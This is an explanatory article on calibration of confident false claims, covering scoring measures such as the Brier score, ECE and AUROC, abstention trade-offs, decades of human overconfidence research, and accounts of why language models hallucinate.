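# Calibration of confident false claims by humans and language models

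## How confidence and accuracy are measured

A confident false claim is a false statement that a speaker makes with high stated confidence or with no sign of doubt. Both people and chat systems such as ChatGPT make such claims. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. A plausible but false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Researchers study how often people and models are wrong while sounding sure, and whether their confidence helps predict when they are wrong. Most of the tools for measuring this are older than language models. Glenn Brier published one in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, and psychologists have long used others on people's answers to quiz questions.

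The seahorse emoji is a small example of an error that people and models share. No such emoji has ever existed. A proposal for one failed in 2018, according to a post by the blogger Theia Vogel quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*. McNeal (2026), in *Meet the next batch of emoji that you'll be using next year*, lists nine new designs, none of them a seahorse. Yet heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that some people on Reddit and TikTok are very sure the emoji exists or once did. GPT-5, the model then behind ChatGPT, also treated it as real, then failed to print it and contradicted itself several times in the same reply.

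The anecdote does not show whether people or models make more errors of this sort. To compare them, researchers would have to ask both the same questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and record how confident the person or model was in it. They would also need a rule for replies like GPT-5's, which start with a claim and later retract it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures need only a confidence score and a correctness verdict for each answer.

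### One hundred answers

Suppose a speaker, human or machine, answers 100 questions and gives a confidence of either 90% or 60% each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| All answers | 100 | 76 | 24 | 76% |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the claims a calibrated speaker makes with 80% confidence are true. A speaker can be calibrated at 60% confidence but not at 90%, if only 80% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers, so a single answer cannot show it. It is also separate from knowledge, because someone who knows very little can be perfectly calibrated by expressing suitably low confidence.

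Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, in percentage points. If a speaker gives 80 answers with 90% confidence and 20 with 60% confidence, their mean confidence is 84%. If 76 of those 100 answers are correct, the speaker is overconfident by 8 points. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, took this measure from psychology and applied it to eleven models.

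Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A speaker who says 70% on half the questions and 90% on the other half, and gets 80% right in both halves, has an overconfidence of zero and is miscalibrated on every question. Expected calibration error, usually shortened to ECE, avoids the cancelling. The analyst sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps by the size of the bins:

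ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − mean confidence|

For the 100 answers, this gives 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.08. The ECE equals the overconfidence here only because the speaker is never underconfident. The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. The speaker who states confidences of 70% and 90% has an ECE of 0.10 with two bins and zero with one.

A more serious weakness of ECE is that it doesn't measure resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A speaker who said 76% every time and was right 76% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but the stated confidence wouldn't help a listener tell which answers to doubt. The common measure of resolution is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher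 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The 76 right and 24 wrong answers make 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 512 pairs (64 × 8), and the wrong answer has it in 192 (12 × 16). The remaining 1,120 are ties, which each count as half. AUROC is therefore (512 + 560) ÷ 1,824, or about 0.59. If the speaker said 80% instead of 90%, calibration would become perfect, but AUROC would stay at 0.59 because the order of the answers would not change.

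In their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) call resolution "metacognitive sensitivity." They warn that AUROC also varies with accuracy. A model may therefore have a higher AUROC than a person only because it answers more questions correctly. Psychologists have a measure that corrects for this, meta-d′, but many comparisons don't use it.

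The Brier score reacts to both calibration and resolution. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better:

Brier score = sum of (confidence − outcome)² ÷ number of answers

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, 80 at 90% confidence and 20 at 60%. At 90%, the 64 right answers add 0.01 each and the 16 wrong ones add 0.81 each. At 60%, the 12 right answers add 0.16 each and the 8 wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 18.4, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.184. The 16 wrong answers at 90% account for about 70% of the total.

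This speaker would have scored slightly better by saying 76% every time (0.182), and better still by stating each group's true rate, 80% and 60% (0.176). The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a speaker gets the best score on average by stating the true probabilities. The differences are small here because the two groups do not differ much in accuracy.

### Sixteen errors and three rates

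Count as confident any answer at 90% or above. The speaker then made 16 confident errors, and there are three ways to report them:

- 16% of all answers were confident errors.
- 20% of the confident answers were wrong.
- 67% of the errors were confident ones.

All of these figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as the rate of confident error. A rate means little unless the writer says what it is a share of. The number of confident errors also depends on the threshold for confidence. At 60%, every answer counts as confident, and confident errors rise to 24.

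The figure of 16% is itself a product of two quantities:

confident errors per answer = how often the speaker is sure × how often a sure answer is wrong

The rate of confident errors is the share of answers a speaker is sure of multiplied by the share of those that are wrong. One speaker might be sure of 80 answers in 100 and wrong about 16 of those, which is 80% × 20%. Another might be sure of only 40 and also wrong about 16, which is 40% × 40%. Both make the same number of confident errors, but a listener should treat them quite differently, because the second is wrong twice as often when sure. If a comparison between people and models reports only the product, readers cannot tell whether one of them is sure too often or is less reliable when sure.

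Published hallucination rates often leave out confidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers on text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in their titles. Only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so. Many published rates are therefore plain error rates, and some include answers in which the model admitted it might be wrong.

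### When the speaker may decline

So far the speaker has had to answer every question, but people and models can also abstain by saying "I don't know". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for separating coverage, the share of questions that the speaker answers, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the speaker declines the 20 questions previously answered with 60% confidence. Coverage drops from 100% to 80%, and risk from 24% to 20%. Wrong answers fall from 24 to 16, but the speaker also gives 12 fewer right answers. There are still 16 confident errors per 100 questions, and they now make up all of the errors instead of two thirds.

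Risk is the share of a speaker's answers that are wrong, and coverage is the share of questions the speaker answers. A speaker who declines every question makes no errors, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that risk is undefined in that case because there are no answers to divide by. Because speakers can make fewer errors just by declining more questions, a fair comparison looks at their risk at the same coverage.

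*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When the models had to answer every question after reasoning step by step, they got 13.1% wrong. When they first rated whether they had the information they needed, and declined if the rating was below 0.90, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions. Skipping the same number of questions at random would have reduced wrong answers to about 11.5%. The rest of the improvement came from greater accuracy on the questions they answered.

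Whether it is better to answer or abstain depends on the penalty for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores each question with a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above τ. At τ = 0.5, the speaker in the example should answer everything, which gives a mean score of 0.26, compared with 0.24 if the 20 doubtful questions are left out. At τ = 0.75, leaving them out is better, with a score of 0.04 rather than 0.01. At τ = 0.85, miscalibration leads a speaker who trusts the 90% confidence to answer the other 80 questions and score −0.04, when abstaining on every question would score zero.

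A hallucination rate can also include abstentions in its denominator, which changes its meaning. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions run by the company Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including abstentions. In the 100-answer example, the rate is 44% (16 ÷ 36) if the speaker declines the doubtful 20. If the speaker answers everything, the rate is 100%, as it would be for anyone who never declined and was never partly right, however much they knew.

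Of two models from 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 because it declined far more questions, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be right. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and Haiku to about 22%. Excluding partly correct answers, about 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with about 58% of Haiku's.

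### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers mostly measure people's confidence by asking them to state it as a number. They can measure a language model's confidence in additional ways because of how it produces text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the same question may get different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

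Token probability can be measured without asking the model to state its confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives long answers low scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. Both measures reflect how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model may put nearly all its probability on one date, for example, but split it among several ways of writing that date.

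The token probability of an answer also depends heavily on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept the answers and their correctness fixed, and changed only the preceding text. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers changed as well as the scale of the scores. Researchers who describe a model as overconfident "by token probability" therefore need to specify what text preceded the answer when they measured it.

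Token probabilities are also hard to interpret as confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token C is nearly certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem when they planned to score token probabilities against correctness. They also could not get usable token probabilities from GPT-o3 or the DeepSeek models.

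A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chat system, and it is the only one of the four readings that lets researchers ask a person and a model the same question in the same words. But the number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Like people's estimates, the numbers tend to be round. On one of the tests that Michael and colleagues ran, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of those from models that reason first and fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

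*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Most pairs of answers therefore tie on confidence, and AUROC cannot rise far above 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model with such a poor result may have no internal signal of its own uncertainty, or may have one and fail to put it into words.

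Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence rating. They judge its confidence from wording such as "probably" or "I'm not certain", or from the lack of it. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, reasoning that current models are fluent by default and a flat statement gives the reader no cue to check it. This measure is close to what a reader sees, but it is coarse because it groups unhedged answers that the model would rate at 55% with those it would rate at 99%.

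Researchers also differ on whether to count a hedged wrong answer as an error, class it as uncertainty or exclude it. Kim and colleagues class an answer like "I am not sure but maybe…" as uncertainty and don't count it as a hallucination. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Their grading rules mark a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedged it. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies with phrases such as "maybe" from their analysis.

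The remaining approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer recurs. Wei and colleagues did this 100 times per question and found that more frequent answers were more often right. Steyvers and Peters point to a similar theory in psychology, in which people's sense of certainty comes from how well the candidate answers in their minds agree. The method takes a lot of computation, and it needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

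Checking whether a model's answers agree doesn't catch errors that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that models repeated, with the same meaning, in all of 15 further samples. A detector based on agreement had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, about as good as guessing or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. Part of that gap exists because the researchers selected the repeated errors for their consistency. They also found that as models in the Qwen and Llama families grew larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

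## How often people are wrong when they feel sure

In quiz experiments from the 1970s, people were wrong about one in five times when they said they were certain. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave that figure in a summary of studies that used several types of question and several ways of stating confidence. People were also overconfident when they were less than certain, typically getting about 60% right when they gave 70% confidence and about 75% right when they gave 90%.

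The figure for certainty comes from *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In their basic task, people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. They then gave the probability that they had chosen correctly, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

People who rarely use probabilities might write "100%" loosely, so the researchers also asked for odds. They showed people pairs of causes of death and asked which was more common in the United States and what odds they would give that they were right. Confidence and accuracy matched fairly well up to odds of about 3 to 1, or 75%. Beyond that, accuracy rose very little. People were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to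 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, although odds of 10,000 to 1 allow for only about one error in 10,000 answers.

The researchers then offered a bet on the answers to which a person had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. For each of these answers, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones. The person would pay a dollar for every wrong answer and receive a dollar for every red chip. The bet was therefore fair or favorable for anyone who was wrong no more than once in 51 answers. Of 42 people, 39 were willing to play, and 13 of 19 in another group agreed when the game was for real money, so people apparently meant what they said about their confidence. The second group was wrong on about 12% of these answers, compared with the 2% that odds of 50 to 1 imply.

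### Hard and easy questions

How overconfident people look depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. People got 53% right, barely better than guessing, but their mean confidence was 68%. On easier material, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank and then reversed. Juslin, Winman and Olsson report in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence on sets of questions where people got less than about 75% right, and underconfidence on sets where they got more right.

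This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. The same group can look overconfident on a hard quiz and underconfident on an easy one, so a single figure for human overconfidence means little without the share of questions people answered correctly.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" also covers different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three of them:

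- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, such as believing you got five questions right when you got three.
- Overplacement is ranking yourself too high relative to other people.
- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, whether or not the belief flatters you.

They measured all three in one experiment with 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, students gave a probability for every score they might have received, from 0 to 10, and did the same for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Students earned more money for more accurate probabilities.

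| Quiz | Mean score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but ranked themselves too low. On easy quizzes they did the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this by people's limited information, without assuming that they are vain or want to look good. Suppose a student expects to score 5 on a quiz that turns out to be easy, and scores 9. Unsure how it went, the student may guess 8. The student knows even less about how others did, so the guess for them may be 7, closer to the original 5. The student has then underestimated both scores and overestimated the difference between them.

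Overprecision didn't reverse in this way and appeared at every level of difficulty. For each set of probabilities a student gave, Moore and Healy took the range of scores whose combined probability was closest to 90%. These ranges averaged 90.5%, but they contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. That figure was 55.1% before students had seen the quiz and 85.6% after they had taken it, which was still too low. Moore and Healy say that their theory doesn't explain this overprecision.

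A confident false claim is closest to overprecision, which means being too sure of a particular belief. The usual two-choice quiz cannot separate overprecision from overestimation, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overrating your chance of having got it right. Questions that ask for a range avoid this problem, and people do badly on them. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for the US Defense Department, reported that 20% to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%.

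### Trick questions

One objection to the quiz results is that the researchers chose misleading questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) developed this concern into a theory of where confidence comes from.

Suppose you have to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If you remember both populations, you feel certain. If not, you look for a cue, such as whether only one of the cities has a soccer team in the top German league. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. According to the theory, people learn from experience how reliable a cue is and report that as their confidence. Someone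 who follows the soccer cue would therefore be about 91% confident and, over all such pairs, right about 91% of the time.

If a quiz writer prefers surprising questions, and half of the chosen pairs are exceptions to the rule, the same person will still say 91% but will be right only half the time. The person will look overconfident by 41 points despite having learned the cue correctly. Quiz writers like questions such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (the answer is Rome).

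To test this, the researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the second, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked about all 300 possible pairs. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' mean confidence was 66.7% but they got 52.9% right, an overconfidence of 13.8 points. On the city pairs, their mean confidence was 70.8% and they got 71.7% right, so they were not overconfident overall.

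Even with fair sampling, students were sometimes wrong when they felt certain. They were right on 72.4% of the general-knowledge answers they marked as 100% certain, and on 90.8% of the city answers they marked that way. Fair sampling thus cut the error rate for certain answers from about 28% to 9%. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to memory, because people sometimes recall a wrong fact that feels right.

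Their totals also show how much the three rates of confident error from the previous section can differ. Across both sets, students gave 27,999 answers and marked 5,166 of them as certain. About 11% of the certain answers were wrong. These confident errors made up about 2% of all answers and 7% of all errors, because students were certain less than a fifth of the time.

After every 50 questions, students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, their estimates were only about one too low on average, even though they were far too confident in individual answers. On the city questions, their estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues think people judge a total by how they usually do on quizzes, which tend to contain trick questions, and judge a single answer by what they know about cities.

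The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city questions were easier. If people are less overconfident on easy questions, the experiment doesn't show that trick questions cause overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky asked people about American states and found overconfidence on topics where they answered between 49% and 68% of the questions correctly. Sieck (2007) concludes from their results that the choice of questions cannot fully explain overconfidence.

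### Noise in the reports

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, objected on statistical grounds that random error in how people report their confidence can make their probabilities look both too cautious and too bold at once. These two results came from separate lines of research that had seemed to contradict each other.

Suppose someone answers 300 questions and privately feels 50% sure of 100 answers, 75% sure of another 100, and 100% sure of the rest. These feelings are perfectly calibrated, so 50, 75 and 100 of the answers are right, respectively. The person then misreports some of the feelings by mistake. A fifth of the 50% answers and a fifth of the 100% answers are reported as 75%. A fifth of the 75% answers are reported as 50%, and another fifth as 100%.

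| Reported confidence | Private confidence of these answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 at 50%, 20 at 75% | 55 of 100 |
| 75% | 20 at 50%, 60 at 75%, 20 at 100% | 75 of 100 |
| 100% | 20 at 75%, 80 at 100% | 95 of 100 |

This person was never wrong when privately certain, but 5% of the answers they reported as certain were wrong. An analyst who sorts the answers by reported confidence will therefore see overconfidence at the top of the scale. Another analyst of the same 300 answers could start with the 100 that the person really knew and find a mean reported confidence of 95%, which looks like underconfidence.

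The same slips can create a hard-easy effect. On a test so hard that every private feeling is 50%, reports can only slip upward. If 20 of 100 reports slip to 75%, the mean report is 55%, but only 50 answers are right, so the person looks overconfident by 5 points. Reports can only slip downward on a test so easy that every private feeling is 100%, and 20 slips to 75% would make the person look underconfident by 5 points.

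But noise does not explain everything. Over the full 300 questions, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the slips have created no overconfidence on average. Harvey (1997) complained that people who make the noise argument seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. The slips would also have to be very common to match the early experiments. For 20% of the certain answers to be wrong in this example, 80 of every 100 would have to be answers that the person privately held at 75%. If 5% of the claims that someone calls certain are false, a listener faces the same risk whether the errors come from bad judgment or careless reporting.

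### What later tests found

By 1998, researchers had collected enough data to compare the explanations. Juslin and colleagues gathered results from 130 groups of people who had answered two-choice general-knowledge questions. They counted a set of questions as random only if the researchers who created it had defined a population, such as all countries of the world, and sampled from it at random.

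| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident on questions that researchers had selected and questions drawn at random, but they got fewer of the selected ones right, as Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted. To answer Griffin and Tversky, Juslin and colleagues then compared only hard sets of matching difficulty, on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 points on the random ones. The way researchers chose the questions therefore affected overconfidence even at the same difficulty, but didn't account for all of it.

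They also tried to find out how much of the hard-easy effect was real. Besides noise at the ends of the scale, they pointed to a problem in the arithmetic. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so chance variation in accuracy changes both how hard a quiz looks and how overconfident the group looks. Suppose a group would get 75% right in the long run and reports a mean confidence of 75%. If it gets 70% on one quiz by chance, the quiz looks hard and the group looks overconfident by 5 points. If it gets 80%, the quiz looks easy and the group looks underconfident by 5 points.

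Splitting each quiz in half avoids this. The researchers used one half to measure how hard the questions were and the other half to measure overconfidence. They also used a statistical model to remove the effect of noise at the ends of the scale. In 17 sets of random questions from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the share of right answers before these two corrections, and by 2 points after them. The smaller drop was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

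The uncertainty around that last figure allows for a fall of nearly 5 points, and Juslin and colleagues warned that errors could build up when they combined corrections. Still, their results make it hard to treat the full hard-easy effect as a fact about how people think. They also weaken the idea that people are universally overconfident about general knowledge. The researchers found no study with randomly selected questions in which people got more than 75% right and were significantly overconfident.

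Their conclusion covers only average confidence on two-choice questions. People who said they were certain were still wrong 9% of the time on random city pairs. The conclusion also doesn't extend to questions that ask for a range for a number, where Juslin and colleagues accepted that people are more overconfident. They attributed most of the difference to noise, but some of it to a real bias, in which people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it.

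### Forecasters and feedback

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people whose confidence can be trusted. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every weather prediction should come with a number showing how much confidence it deserved. American forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since 1965. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined nearly 25,000 rain forecasts made in Chicago over four years and found them very well calibrated.

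Plous (1993), in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, lists weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as people who show little or no overconfidence, and notes that all three groups regularly find out how their judgments turned out. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, then makes another forecast of the same kind.

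Feedback may not fully explain the forecasters' calibration, because they have other advantages. They know how often it rains at a given time of year, and they have statistical forecasts to start from. They also have to forecast every day's weather, so nobody selects misleading days for them. In that respect their work resembles the random city pairs more than the trivia quiz. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the forecasters' years of practice might explain their skill, but said researchers still had to find out how much training people need and what kind of feedback works best.

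Laboratory attempts to improve calibration have had mixed results. Sieck describes an experiment in which people became less overconfident after learning how they had done on a few especially tough questions at the start of a test, but they may have learned only to expect more tricks. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) similarly thought that the few methods that had worked might have suggested to people how to change their answers without giving them a better feeling for what they knew. Warning people about overconfidence doesn't seem to help. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of their students, who were then just as confident as the others. Promising a prize for the best performance made students slightly more confident but no more accurate.

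Expertise without this kind of practice helps less. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment with people outside those fields. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts. A listener who relies on an expert's confident tone will hear fewer errors, but will be no better able to detect the remaining ones from that tone.

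### Claims outside the quiz

Quiz studies do not measure how often people state falsehoods in conversation. Quiz researchers pick the topic and usually require an answer, while people in conversation mostly choose what to talk about and can stay silent or change the subject. They may therefore avoid many errors they would make on a quiz. They can also make claims that no quiz would prompt and that nobody marks right or wrong.

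Over-claiming tests come a little closer, because they let people say they don't know something at all. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Delroy Paulhus and colleagues gave people a list of 150 names and terms, one in five of them invented, and asked how familiar each one was, from "never heard of it" to "know it very well". The researchers could then compare the ratings for real and invented items to separate what people knew from how readily they claimed to know things.

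The psychologist David Dunning has described a study in which about 90% of respondents claimed some knowledge of at least one of nine made-up concepts, such as "plates of parallax". That figure overstates how often people make confident false claims, because each person was asked about nine concepts and even a faint sense of familiarity counted.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms. The link held even when the researchers warned people that some terms on a list were made up. They also gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more expert. Those people then claimed to know more places that do not exist.

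People make some false claims in surveys because the question invites an answer and doesn't make it easy to say "I don't know". For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law they had invented. About a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

People also state falsehoods because they misremember. Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that a person reports without meaning to deceive, as some patients do after brain damage. Psychologists have extended the term to healthy people who fill gaps in what they remember or understand about themselves. These people can be very confident when they are wrong. The morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had students write down how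 they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, they asked 44 of them again. Eleven got every major detail wrong compared with their first account. The group's mean accuracy score was under 3 out of 7, while its mean confidence was above 4 out of 5. The study covered one event and a small group, so it shows that people can be sincerely and confidently wrong about their own past, but not how often they are.

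People can also give false reasons for their own choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. On the rest they explained a choice they had not made, and sounded as certain as when they explained their real choices. Sometimes they pointed to features that only the rejected face had.

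Diary studies come closest to counting the falsehoods in everyday talk. In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), Bella DePaulo and colleagues had people record their lies for a week. College students reported about two a day, and people from the local community about one. In *Spinning the Stories of Our Lives* (2004), Elizabeth Marsh and Barbara Tversky had students record occasions when they told others about events in their lives. The students called 42% of these retellings inaccurate, and said they had exaggerated, left out or otherwise changed something in 61%. Diaries miss the falsehoods that speakers believe.

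## Why language models state falsehoods confidently

Language models sometimes invent an answer even when the user has asked them not to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model so that it gives useful answers. Kalai and three colleagues argue that pretraining leads base models to make errors even if all the text is true, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then favor guessing over abstaining. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large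 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

### Generating statements and judging them

A model trained only on true statements can avoid producing false ones by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting its training text. To show why ordinary base models do err, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In their version of this task, half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random.

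Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The researchers count a statement as judged valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A model that rarely wrote errors, and otherwise matched its training text, would put most of its probability on valid statements and would therefore judge them well. If the training text offers no way to tell valid statements from errors, the model will judge badly and must also write errors:

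error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The doubling is there because valid statements make up only half of the judging task. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training source.

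If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible dates, 364 of which are wrong. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, and so classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for all the dates except the true one, giving a misjudgment rate of 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

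A model in this position assigns a probability of less than 0.3% to the date in its answer, so it isn't confident as measured by token probability. But the software picks one date and prints it without qualification, so the reader sees a confident false claim. A second attempt may well produce a different date, as happened with Kalai's birthday.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. The training penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the text above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so training should close the gap.

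The bound allows a model to make fewer errors when δ is larger. Suppose the training text answers questions about obscure birthdays with a date 80% of the time and with "I don't know" 20% of the time. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is 0.8. Kalai and colleagues therefore call a base model calibrated when its output matches its training text in this respect. This differs from calibration in the sense of stated confidence matching accuracy, and a chat system could stop matching its training text while its stated confidence still matched its accuracy.

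### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. In a sample from a large population, the share of observations that occur only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new.

If the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. The model can only guess these birthdays, and almost every guess will be wrong, so a calibrated base model should have an error rate of about 20% or more on birthdays. Facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, have a singleton rate near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

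The exact bound subtracts some corrections and holds with at least 99% probability. For *N* training statements and 364 wrong dates per person, it is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

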